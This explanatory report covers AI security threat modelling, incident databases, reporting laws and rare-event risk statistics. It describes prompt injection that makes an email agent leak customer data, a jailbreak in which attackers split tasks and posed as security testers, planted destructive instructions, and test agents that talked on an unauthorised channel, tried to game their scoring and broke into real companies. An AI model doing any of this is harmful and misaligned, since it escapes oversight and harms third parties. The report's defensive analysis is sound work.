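Seven of those developers rated the methods in a survey on seven points, including whether each method found important threats, whether it suggested clear countermeasures and how much effort regular use would take. ThreatFinderAI came first on all seven points. Every method got its lowest score for threats that involve human behaviour, which matches the gaps in the table.

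That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the developers had not used any of the methods. They had read a report describing the methods and their results, including the comparison with OWASP's list, so they had already seen where the gaps were. Their ratings of effort were guesses. The researchers themselves treat the survey as a record of first impressions.

In their comments, the developers singled out prompt injection, data poisoning and the disclosure of sensitive information as the most valuable findings. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said that the team would not have spotted on its own that data could leak through the cloud provider's interface. Even a method that covers four risks out of nine would be an improvement for a team like this, which had already built a system in which language models read strangers' emails. The developers said that templates,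 a short training session and a connection to their existing task-tracking software would make them adopt such a method.

### Whether researchers assume the right attacker

Threat modelling methods for AI systems take most of their attacks from research, either directly or through catalogues. If researchers study attackers who have more access than real ones do, analysts will spend time on threats that their systems don't face.

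The largest attempt to check this, now several years old, is *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023). Between April and July 2023, it surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. It asked what outsiders could see and change in the participants' systems and what they could send to them, and compared the answers with published surveys of attack papers.

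Nearly a third of participants (32.8%) let outsiders send inputs to the model and see its outputs, but nothing more. A quarter (25.1%) gave outsiders no access at all. Another 7.4% accepted inputs from outsiders without showing them the results. Only 1.8% made everything public, including the training data and the model's weights. Another quarter did not answer all the questions.

Outsiders had the access needed for white-box evasion in only 4.1% of cases, compared with 34.6% for black-box evasion.

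The comparison for training data is less direct. Only 6.6% of participants said that outsiders had access to their training data, while 71.6% said that they did not. But an attacker can also tamper with public data before a company collects it, so Grosse and colleagues used the share of training data from public sources to estimate how much an attacker could alter. About 30% of participants used no public data, 20.4% got less than 10% of their data from public sources, and at most 10.7% got between 10% and 30%. Most attack papers assume that same range, with 10% to 30% of the training data altered in 13 of 16 papers on poisoning and 20 of 32 on backdoors.

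A company might take half its data from thousands of public websites, of which an attacker controls two. The estimate therefore probably overstates the share that any one attacker could alter, which makes the papers' assumptions look even more generous.

Grosse and colleagues made the same comparison for the number of queries an attacker could send. The columns for papers show how many queries their attacks needed.

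| Number of queries | Black-box evasion papers | Model-stealing papers | Share of participants allowing this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | – | 15.6% |

Of the participants, 19.1% did not say how many queries they allowed. Most who answered allowed either very few or an unlimited number, whereas most attacks needed a number in between. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers assume impractical numbers of queries.

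The mismatch is smaller than it looks in the table, however, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows a million. The relevant figure is the number of systems that allow at least as many queries as the attack needs. Adding up the rows shows that an attack needing 100,000 queries could have reached the systems of about 17% of participants, and one needing 100 could have reached about 29%. Attacks that need fewer queries would reach more systems, as Grosse and colleagues acknowledge, but the attacks in the middle of the table were already a realistic danger to a sizeable minority. The same reasoning applies to training data, since anyone who can alter 40% of it can also alter 15%.

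The survey has other limits. Participants described their own systems, so it covers only the ways in that they knew about. Three-quarters worked for companies based in Europe or North America. Grosse and colleagues also counted a company's clients as part of the company rather than as outsiders, and asked about access within the company separately. The rival in the email example signed up as a customer, so its access would not appear in any of the figures above.

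Participants in Grosse and colleagues' study who knew more about AI security did not restrict access any more than the others did. The researchers suspect that access depends on things they did not ask about, such as the company's business model. If so, a product team decides much of the threat model when it chooses what customers can do, possibly before anyone from security has seen the design.

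### Attackers look for the cheapest way in

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, makes a broader criticism of attack research. A gradient measures how a small change to each part of an input would change the model's output. Many of the best-known evasion attacks use gradients to find the smallest change that will fool the model. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers generally get what they want by simpler means and have no reason to compute gradients.

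*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) summarises the economic argument that a defence should raise the attacker's costs as much as possible for as little money as possible. As in an attack tree, where different routes lead to the same goal, hardening a model against subtle changes to images achieves little if an attacker can get the same result by tricking the help desk over the phone.

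Appel's literature review lists other differences between research and practice. Researchers tend to study models in isolation, while companies run them as parts of larger systems. Most attack papers concern evasion, but practitioners worry more about poisoning and model theft.

Practitioners' worries are not a reliable guide to threats, because many practitioners know little about AI security. Appel cites a study by Franziska Boenisch and colleagues in which almost two-thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks the researchers mentioned, which included poisoning and evasion. A survey of practitioners' concerns will therefore understate the threats they have never heard of.

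Newer evidence weakly supports this. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, found that professionals with a background in cybersecurity were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. But they surveyed only 12 people, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. They also ran six such tests, and neither result for cybersecurity (p = 0.017 and p = 0.035) would remain significant after the usual correction for multiple tests. Security training plausibly matters more than knowledge of machine learning, but this study can't establish that.

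### What language models and agents have changed

Grosse and colleagues did not want people who only used services like ChatGPT in their survey. That made sense in early 2023, when they were studying companies that built or trained models. As a result, though, the survey provides little information about firms like the one with the email assistant.

The number of queries outsiders can send is a poor measure of exposure for a firm whose model reads incoming email. Anyone who knows the address can put text in front of the model without querying it or seeing its output. Yet if the firm let nobody outside query the model, it would have been in the survey's safest group.

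Prompt injection also fits the argument of Apruzzese and colleagues rather well. The attacker can write the instructions in ordinary English, without knowing the model's weights or training data, and no longer needs the expertise in machine learning that attack papers once took for granted.

Dependence on other companies' models was already common in 2023. In the survey, 48.1% of participants took a third-party model and trained it further on their own data, and 88.8% used open-source code. Researchers had studied backdoors in third-party models by then. Yet three threat-modelling methods published in 2024 all failed to identify supply-chain vulnerabilities in a system that ran on rented models.

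Agents widen the gap further, because the damage depends on what the agent can do as well as on what the model can be made to say. Older threat models of AI describe the attacker's knowledge and access in detail but treat a wrong output as the end of the attack, when with an agent it may be the first step. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third place in OWASP's list, which suggests that specialists have noticed the problem. The three methods in the comparison predate most of this. Newer methods may handle agents better, but nobody has yet tested them in a similar way.

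### Grading attackers by their resources

If attackers weigh costs against benefits, a threat model should state what its attacker can afford. The best-known attempt to do this for AI comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues consider how a frontier developer could stop someone from stealing its models. They identify 38 ways of attacking the weights and divide attackers into five grades:

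| Grade | Type of operation | Approximate budget | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 | Days |
| 2 | A skilled professional looking for opportunities | $10,000 | Weeks |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million | Months |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | $10 million | A year |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion | Years |

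Each grade has a matching security level, which describes the protection a developer would need to stop that attacker. A developer can then replace "we are secure" with a claim that someone can test, such as "we could probably stop a criminal syndicate but not a state". To use the grades, a company must also decide which attackers it is not trying to stop. A small firm may sensibly decide that it can't keep out a foreign intelligence service, but a frontier developer may not have that option.

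The grades describe what an attacker can spend, but the protection needed at each grade depends on the asset. RAND's levels concern weights, which sit on a developer's servers and take effort to steal. The email firm's provider might protect its weights well enough to defeat a criminal syndicate, but that would not make the firm's customer file any safer. In the attack tree for the assistant, the cheapest route to another customer's records cost $600, which an amateur could afford.

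## The public record of AI security incidents

If the rival did steal another customer's records through the email assistant, the theft might never become public. The firm might not notice the theft. If it did, it would have to decide whether this was an attack on an AI system, an ordinary data breach or a software fault, and whether anyone outside needed to know. Analysts who want to learn from attacks on other people's systems depend on how firms make these decisions.

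### What counts as an incident

An AI security incident is an event that harms or imminently endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, or of other systems through it. *Position* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, only for incidents that involve AI systems and result from attacks. The AI Incident Database, a public archive run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, has a broader scope. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), it accepts any alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system, with or without an attack, and files harms that have yet to happen separately as "issues".

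Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a definition of "incident" for a future American reporting law. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose unacceptable dangers such as helping with a large cyberattack. Any later event that weakened a claim in that argument would be an incident. A user could cause one without harming anybody, by getting the model to do something the developer had said it could not do.

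The definitions differ on four kinds of case. The first is an attack on a model. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) includes Anthropic's allegation that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to train their own models on answers from its model Claude. The second is an attack made with a model. In July 2025, Ukrainian authorities reported malware called LAMEHUG, which they attributed to a Russian state-backed group. The malware uses a language model to write the commands it runs on infected computers. The third is a theft from an AI company, such as a hypothetical break-in in which a thief takes the payroll. The fourth is an agent exceeding its authority, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when, during a test, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

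| Case | Broad definition above | Bieringer and colleagues | AI Incident Database | Ortega |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals copy Claude's abilities | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone alleges harm | Only if it weakens a safety claim |
| LAMEHUG | Yes | No, this is misuse of AI | Yes | Only if a frontier developer had ruled it out |
| Payroll theft | No | No | No | No |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Probably, if the model had been released |

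These answers are interpretations, and some could easily change. For example, if the payroll thief had also copied a model's weights, the first two definitions would cover the theft. The agent is the hardest case for a definition that requires an attack, because no person set out to attack Hugging Face. To Hugging Face's security staff, though, it was an ordinary intrusion.

Near misses cause further disagreement about what counts as an incident. In July 2025, someone added instructions to Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, telling an agent to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon unknowingly released the altered version four days later. According to Amazon, the code did not run because the attacker had made a syntax error. Bieringer and colleagues would count this event because they include those that only potentially endanger a system, but someone who counts only events that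 caused damage would leave it out.

### How many incidents there are

*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) checked OWASP's ranking of risks to language-model applications against 7,714 incidents. The researchers could assign 6,639 of them to a risk category. Of those, 6,297 came from three public databases of software vulnerabilities, and the other 342 came from a collection of news stories about harms such as algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes.

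About 95% of the usable entries are vulnerability records, which show that a weakness exists but not that an attacker has used it. OWASP's group for agent security separately selected 46 incidents involving agents. When the researchers sorted these into the same categories, they reproduced only 26% of the label assignments. They call this "corroboration, not proof", but so low a figure is weak corroboration.

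The AI Incident Database records actual events. By March 2026 it held 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Counting reports instead of incidents would quadruple the total. Both numbers include every kind of harm, and Bieringer and colleagues found that the database mostly covers subjects other than security.

Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections as of 25 June 2025. The largest, run by the OECD, had more than 4,500 entries, and the smallest, MITRE's case studies, had 31. AIRD, the only one devoted entirely to AI security, had more than 2,000 entries, yet Bieringer and colleagues describe it as having few incidents. Only one of the nine, a set of 32 incidents collected by Grosse and colleagues, used anonymous reports. Anonymous reporting evidently brings in some cases, but 32 is too few to show how many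 remain hidden.

ATLAS is the most useful of these sources for separating real attacks from demonstrations, because MITRE labels each case study "incident" or "exercise". Of the 39 case studies numbered 27 to 65, which MITRE added between April 2025 and July 2026, 11 are incidents and 28 are exercises. Cunningham and Dotter report more than 20 new case studies from the latest phase of MITRE's project, but that figure is not a count of new attacks.

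Some exercises come very close to real attacks. In 2025 the security company Zenity built a copy of a customer service agent that the consultancy McKinsey used. The agent read incoming email, looked up the customer's history and wrote to the right consultant. By sending the copy emails containing instructions, Zenity's researchers got it to retrieve private customer data and email it to them. The rival's attack in the email example is nearly the same.

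In another exercise, a researcher published an add-on for the agent OpenClaw with a hidden but harmless payload, and 16 users ran it within eight hours. MITRE calls this an exercise because of the researcher's intentions, although the users did run a stranger's code on their own machines.

The 11 real incidents are a mixed group. The dates below are MITRE's, and some mark when an incident was discovered or publicly reported rather than when it happened.

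| Incident | Date | What happened | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing detector | December 2022 | Criminals altered brand logos to fool a model that detects fake websites, but other parts of the system caught them | Norton Research Group |
| LLMjacking | May 2024 | Thieves used stolen logins to run language models at other people's expense | Sysdig |
| ProKYC | October 2024 | Criminals sold a deepfake tool for passing identity checks | Cato CTRL |
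| Storm-2139 | December 2024 | A group used stolen logins and got round Microsoft's safeguards to make harmful images | Microsoft |
| Malicious models | February 2025 | Someone uploaded models to Hugging Face that contained malware | ReversingLabs |
| LAMEHUG | June 2025 | Malware used a language model to write its commands | CERT-UA, Ukraine's government response team |
| Skynet | June 2025 | Prototype malware contained a prompt injection against AI malware detectors, which failed on the models tested | Check Point |
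| SesameOp | July 2025 | Spies hid communications with their malware in traffic to an OpenAI service | Microsoft |
| Amazon Q | July 2025 | Someone planted destructive instructions in a coding assistant | Amazon |
| Postmark | September 2025 | A fake email tool for agents secretly copied users' messages to its author | Koi |
| Copying of Claude | February 2026 | Three companies allegedly trained models on Claude's answers | Anthropic |

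Attackers tried to fool a model or copy its abilities in at most five of the eleven cases: the phishing detector, ProKYC, Storm-2139, Skynet and the copying of Claude. In the others, they stole logins, planted malicious software or used an AI service as a tool. Two of the five attempts failed, at least against the systems described. For ProKYC, the evidence is that the tool was on sale and could defeat identity checks. That leaves two clear cases of a successful real attack on a model among the 39 case studies, with ProKYC as a possible third. The count would be higher if it included attacks on the surrounding software, which may do just as much damage when the target is an agent like the email assistant.

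### Why incidents stay unpublished

An attack on a model can leave few obvious traces. Norton's researchers found the altered logos in the logs of a system that had mostly worked. If the rival stole from the email firm, the firm's logs would show the assistant opening a record it was allowed to open and then sending a report, as it does all day. Poisoning is even harder to establish. Bieringer and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave because of polluted data, ordinary low-quality data, a compromised component or faulty code, and that it may be impossible to prove which one was responsible.

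Even when someone notices a problem, people may disagree about whether it is a security problem. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes a case involving Ray, software for running AI workloads on many computers at once. Security scans did not look for a missing permission check in Ray because there was a dispute about whether it was a flaw or a feature. Attackers used the gap for seven months to steal information and computing power, and one estimate put the cost of the hijacked machines at almost $1 billion.

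Responsibility for fixing a flaw can be just as unclear. Researchers at the security company Lumia showed that an attacker with access to a computer could steal login tokens from the desktop apps for Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Anthropic closed the report as informational because the attack was local. Microsoft said the attack did not cross a security boundary, and OpenAI said it was Microsoft's problem to fix. Each reply may be defensible, but a customer reading all three would not know who was responsible. Bieringer and colleagues cite earlier research in which staff tended to assume that security belonged to another team, and they expect AI to make this worse.

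Companies also have good reasons to keep quiet. A firm that announces a theft may face claims from its customers, and most of the benefit of the warning goes to other firms. Legal liability is uncertain when nobody can establish the technical cause. To let others reproduce the attack, the firm might have to share its model or training data, which it probably regards as trade secrets.

For ordinary software, a researcher tells the vendor about a flaw, waits for a repair and then publishes. Bieringer and colleagues argue that this process fails for AI because there may be no repair. After Zenity's demonstration, Microsoft blocked the prompts the researchers had used, but MITRE notes that other prompts may still work. Publishing the details of such an attack could help imitators as much as defenders.

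Existing reporting methods can handle flaws in the software around an AI model. At least four of the recent ATLAS case studies have an entry in CVE, the standard public list of software vulnerabilities. They include the Amazon Q case and EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers demonstrated in 2025. Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw and found no evidence that attackers had used it. Existing methods have much more trouble with a model's general tendency to follow instructions in text that it was only supposed to read, but Bieringer and colleagues overstate the problem when they conclude that applying these methods to AI security is "doomed to fail".

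Bieringer and colleagues suggest that a company that can't share its model could reproduce the failure on a public one, and an independent body could confirm that the two models behave alike. They also suggest that companies could release harmful inputs in batches, which would give developers time to prepare. They acknowledge that the first proposal could lead other companies to test their models for the wrong problem if the investigators have misidentified the cause.

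Confidential sharing avoids some of these difficulties. In September 2024, MITRE opened its AI Incident Sharing site, through which trusted contributors give and receive protected, anonymised data about real incidents. Colter and colleagues compare it to an information-sharing system for aviation safety. The site collects details about the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the attack was detected. A bank might share an incident there that it would never announce publicly. But the announcement of the site gives no count of reports, and outsiders can't see them, so a company can share an incident this way without adding to the public totals above.

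### Who has to report, and to whom

The main legal duties to report incidents apply to developers of the most capable models. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. Bieringer and colleagues object that this definition captures little about how an attack happened. The EU's voluntary code of practice partly makes up for this, because developers who sign it agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights, within five days. Neither the Act nor the code requires the AI Office to publish the reports.

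California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term covers the theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. An intrusion that injured nobody, like the one at Hugging Face, would probably have to qualify under the deception provision, and whether it did would be debatable. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public will see only anonymised annual summaries, starting in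 2027.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

None of these duties would apply to the firm with the email assistant, because it rents its model. If it operated in Europe and the stolen records contained personal data, it would normally have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours, as after any other breach. The authority might record the leak without noting that a language model had caused it.

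Ortega's proposed law would make developers notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could then examine the model to find the cause and require every relevant developer to make the same improvements. Ortega bases this on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, where operators also report near misses. However, the proposal deals with models that the public can already use, so it would not clearly cover accidents during a company's own testing, which included some of the most serious incidents of 2026.

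### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Until late 2025, most of what the public knew about real attacks came from security companies. Then frontier model developers began publishing longer accounts of their own.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Claude had been trained to refuse such requests, but the attackers got around this by dividing the work into innocent-looking tasks and claiming to be doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic itself detected the campaign in September 2025, closed the accounts and informed the affected organisations. It did not name the victims or publish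 technical traces that other defenders could have searched for in their own networks, so outsiders had to take much of the account on trust.

The attack on Hugging Face is better documented, partly because the victim was the first to report it. The attack took place on 11–13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI published a technical report in August. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation.

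The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. They were also supposed to stay within the test, but about 700 joined an attack on a real company. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Incident databases usually have fields for an attacker and a motive, and both are hard to fill in for this case.

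On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. The failure was again in the boundary around the test, which was set up incorrectly. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The earliest incident was in April, about three months before the disclosure. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

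Breakouts like these blur MITRE's distinction between incidents and exercises. The developers intended an exercise, but the organisations whose systems their models entered had not agreed to take part.

Attacks made with models have continued to appear in the public record. MITRE's October 2026 update to ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, added a campaign in which attackers used AI to help breach Mexican government infrastructure. ATLAS includes a case study of LAMEHUG, another attack made with a model. Anyone counting such attacks has to search both catalogues and check for duplicates.

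### Scarce or selective

The public hears about some kinds of AI security incident far more often than others, so "selective" now describes the record as a whole better than "scarce", the word people in the field often use. Within about a year, the number of ATLAS case studies roughly doubled from the 31 that Bieringer and colleagues counted in June 2025, and the investigation of the Hugging Face attack covered the behaviour of more than a thousand agents.

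The last column of the table of real incidents shows who reported each one. Security companies or their research teams reported six of the eleven, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic reported four, and a government team reported one. Security companies publish their findings partly to advertise their services, and they find incidents in the systems their products monitor. Large developers can see misuse of their own models in their accounts and logs. Both have the staff to write detailed reports.

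That column lists no bank, hospital or retailer reporting an attack on its own AI system. Perhaps few such attacks have happened, or perhaps these organisations did not notice them, recorded them as ordinary breaches or discussed them only in confidence. The public record is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

The public record still contains few successful attacks on AI systems run by ordinary firms, which are the cases that the firm with the email assistant most needs. The firm can read in detail how about 700 of OpenAI's agents went beyond a test and joined an attack on a real company, but the closest case in ATLAS to an attack on a system like its own is Zenity's demonstration.

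## What can be learned from few incidents

The firm with the email assistant can learn a good deal from Zenity's demonstration, even though it is only one case. One well-documented case can show that an attack is possible and how it works, but it gives very little information about how often such attacks happen.

One successful demonstration is enough to show that instructions in an email can make an assistant send private records to a stranger, even if many other attempts fail. The firm can also trace the steps of the attack, as described in the account, through its own diagram to see where its system would behave differently.

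The Hugging Face attack showed that AI agents could leave a test and break into a real company, and METR's investigation described how the agents coordinated. But outsiders don't know how many comparable tests ended without trouble, so they can't calculate how often such incidents happen.

Even when the number of systems is known, the rate remains very uncertain after one incident. Suppose 300 firms run similar assistants for a year, one of them suffers a theft, and the theft becomes public. The best estimate of the annual risk is 1 in 300, or 0.33%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.008% to 1.9%. If a theft costs $200,000, a firm's expected loss could be between $17 and $3,700 a year.

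### When nothing has happened yet

Many firms have even less evidence, because they know of no theft from a system like theirs. An observed rate of zero does not show that the risk is zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses how to estimate the probability of an event that could happen but is absent from the data, such as a fatal crash at an airline that has never had one.

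The usual answer is the rule of three. One system-year is one system running for one year, and p is the probability of an incident in each. If system-years are independent, the chance of no incidents in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

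*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided n is above 30.

For 300 system-years without a theft, the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 3/300, or 1% a year. If the true risk were 1% a year, 300 system-years would pass without a theft only about one time in 20. The probability that the risk is below 1% also depends on what the analyst believed beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

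The calculation assumes that any theft would have become public. Suppose only one incident in ten does (an invented figure). Public incidents then occur at a rate of p/10, so the rule bounds p/10 at about 1% and p at about 10%. In general, the bound on p is 3/(n × r), where r is the share of incidents that become public. If r were one in a hundred, the bound would be about 100%, and 300 system-years with no public incident would rule out almost nothing. Nobody knows r for AI security incidents, so anyone who quotes a bound should also state the r they assumed.

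### How prior beliefs change the answer

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what they believed about the incident rate before seeing the data. If incidents happen independently at a constant rate λ, the gamma distribution is a convenient prior. Its two parameters, *a* and *b*, give it about as much weight as having already seen *a* incidents in *b* system-years.

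The gamma prior for the incident rate λ is proportional to λᵃ⁻¹e^(−bλ). If the number of incidents follows a Poisson distribution, the probability of k incidents in n system-years is proportional to λᵏe^(−nλ). Multiplying the two gives another gamma distribution, with parameters a + k and b + n, so the mean estimate of the rate is (a + k)/(b + n). If only a share r of incidents becomes public, n × r replaces n.

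Suppose two analysts both expect a rate of 5% a year. One holds this view loosely, as if she had seen 1 incident in 20 system-years, and the other firmly, as if he had seen 5 in 100. The table gives their average estimates, with the 95% upper limits in brackets.

| Evidence | Loose prior | Firm prior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% (15%) | 5% (9.2%) |
| No incidents in 300 system-years, full reporting | 0.3% (0.9%) | 1.3% (2.3%) |
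| No public incidents in 300 system-years, one in ten reported | 2.0% (6.0%) | 3.8% (7.0%) |
| One incident in 300 system-years, full reporting | 0.6% (1.5%) | 1.5% (2.6%) |

With full reporting and no incidents, both analysts lower their estimates a lot, but his is still four times hers. A single incident doubles her estimate and raises his by only a fifth.

An informative prior can be based on the known risk of something similar. In a medical example from Winkler and colleagues, doctors gave a new contrast agent, a substance that makes scans clearer, to 167 patients, and none had a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the risk, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. A prior centred on the old agent's risk, with no more weight than 28 patients, lowers the upper limit to 0.11%. An analyst of AI systems could start from the rate of break-ins through ordinary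 email software. That comparison is weaker because an AI system, unlike ordinary email software, may follow instructions it finds in an attachment.

Even priors meant to be "neutral" can give very different estimates when there is little data. Winkler and colleagues compared priors that statisticians use to express ignorance. After ten trials without an event, the upper limits on its probability ranged from almost zero to 24%.

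Using the highest plausible estimate of a risk can make a decision less safe. James Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no false alarms. The chance that she had the disorder came to 1.8% using the rule of three's upper bound for the false-alarm rate, but 5.3% using a prior based on medical advice. A firm that assumes the worst about its intrusion detector's false-alarm rate could likewise dismiss a real intrusion. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several such bounds, as they might for an attack with several steps.

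### Why the rate does not stay constant

The rule of three requires independent events and a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* points out, and the gamma-Poisson calculation requires much the same. These assumptions do not hold for AI systems under attack.

Attackers adapt their methods as costs change. If the rival could trick an employee into giving up a password for $300, it would have no reason to spend $600 on attacking the assistant. The assistant's clean record would then reflect the lower price of tricking employees. Once the firm trained its staff to recognise the trick, attacks on the assistant could begin the next day. Publicity can also prompt attacks, because copying a published attack costs less than inventing one.

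The systems also change. Suppose 300 firms run the assistant for a year, and the provider replaces the model after nine months. Only the last three months, or 75 system-years, come from the current model, so the bound is 4% instead of 1%. A new tool or a wider permission could make even those months a poor guide.

If all 300 firms rent the same model, their experiences aren't independent either. A hidden instruction that works on one assistant will probably work on many of the others, so 300 system-years without an incident may provide much less information than 300 independent ones would. For a similar reason, counting the roughly 700 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack as 700 incidents would be a mistake.

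Commercial aviation comes much closer to meeting these conditions. In *Stuck on a Plateau*, Hart (2004), of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reported that the worldwide rate of fatal airline accidents had fallen for about 30 years and then stayed "stubbornly constant" for many more. A stable rate makes past counts a reasonable guide to the near future.

### Security advice that no observation can refute

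Observers may be unable to pin down a rate, and *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues that they also can't learn from observation which defences are necessary.

No observation can prove that a system is secure, because a successful attack, which would prove it insecure, may not have happened yet. This makes the claim "you must do X to be secure" impossible to refute, since the counterexample would be a system that doesn't do X and is known to be secure. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, and even this does not refute the advice that passwords must be longer.

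One break-in, however, refutes the claim that X is *enough* for security. Herley applies this to security goals, including those that come from threat modelling. If a team meets all its goals and an attacker still gets in by a route the team had not considered, the goals were not enough, and the team adds another. But no event can show that a goal was unnecessary, so the list of defences keeps growing.

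The resulting advice can be impossible to follow. Herley cites a calculation that memorising a different random password of moderate strength for each of 100 accounts would mean memorising as much information as the first 1,362 digits of pi contain. No one has a good way to decide which advice to drop, either. Herley also cites a survey in which 231 security experts differed widely on how important various pieces of advice were.

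One objection is that security is a matter of degree. When the paper appeared, a reader of Schneier's blog asked, "insecure to whom, your neighbor or the NSA?" Herley had already considered this objection. It changes the claim to "X improves security", which people could test by comparing users who do X with users who don't. But if both groups fare equally well, supporters of X can explain the result away. They can say that X, like a lifeboat, helps only in an emergency, that attackers may be using an easier route for now, or that the attack may be too rare to measure. If it hits one user in a million each year, the comparison would need millions of users over several years. Such explanations are often correct, so it would be unreasonable to ban them.

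*Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes developing security claims through counterexamples, much as Karl Popper thought scientific theories developed and Imre Lakatos thought mathematical theorems did. This is a sensible way to improve claims that a defence is sufficient, which Herley agrees can be refuted, but it doesn't help a firm find out whether it can safely drop a defence.

Herley's own partial answer is more useful. Anyone who recommends a defence should state when it should make a visible difference. The email firm could predict that, when a PDF contains hidden instructions, an assistant with access to every record will leak other customers' data more often than one restricted to the sender's record. It could test this with a thousand PDFs of its own before any real attack. If the two assistants leaked equally often, the prediction would fail. The test would not show whether a rival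 will ever send such a PDF, so the firm would still have to judge that.

Giving predictions a time limit also helps, because Herley's argument concerns those without one. Suppose a vendor claims that 5% of assistants without its filter will suffer a theft each year. If every theft became public, 300 unfiltered system-years without a reported theft would contradict the claim, since the upper bound on the yearly rate would be 1%. If only one theft in ten became public, the bound would be 10% and the claim would survive, so secrecy about incidents makes bad security advice harder to refute.

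### Learning more from each case

*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organisations learn when "history is not generous with experience". Organisations can study an event in more detail, interpret it in more than one way, and consider events that did not happen, such as near misses and hypothetical histories (imagined but plausible courses of events).

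Drawing on March's work, the Flight Safety Foundation (2022), a non-profit organisation for aviation safety, recommends treating unique events as "detailed stories rather than single data points". Zenity's case counts as only one observation in a statistical estimate, but the email firm could ask why the agent could see so much of the customer database, whether anyone would have noticed the outgoing message, and which single change would have stopped the attack.

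Considering several interpretations of an incident helps investigators avoid settling on one cause too early. In the Hugging Face attack, an engineer might blame the failed isolation between agents, while a researcher might blame training that made the agents pursue the test score too strongly. Someone in charge of monitoring might ask why OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to find that its own agents were probably responsible. All three could be right, and each would recommend a different fix.

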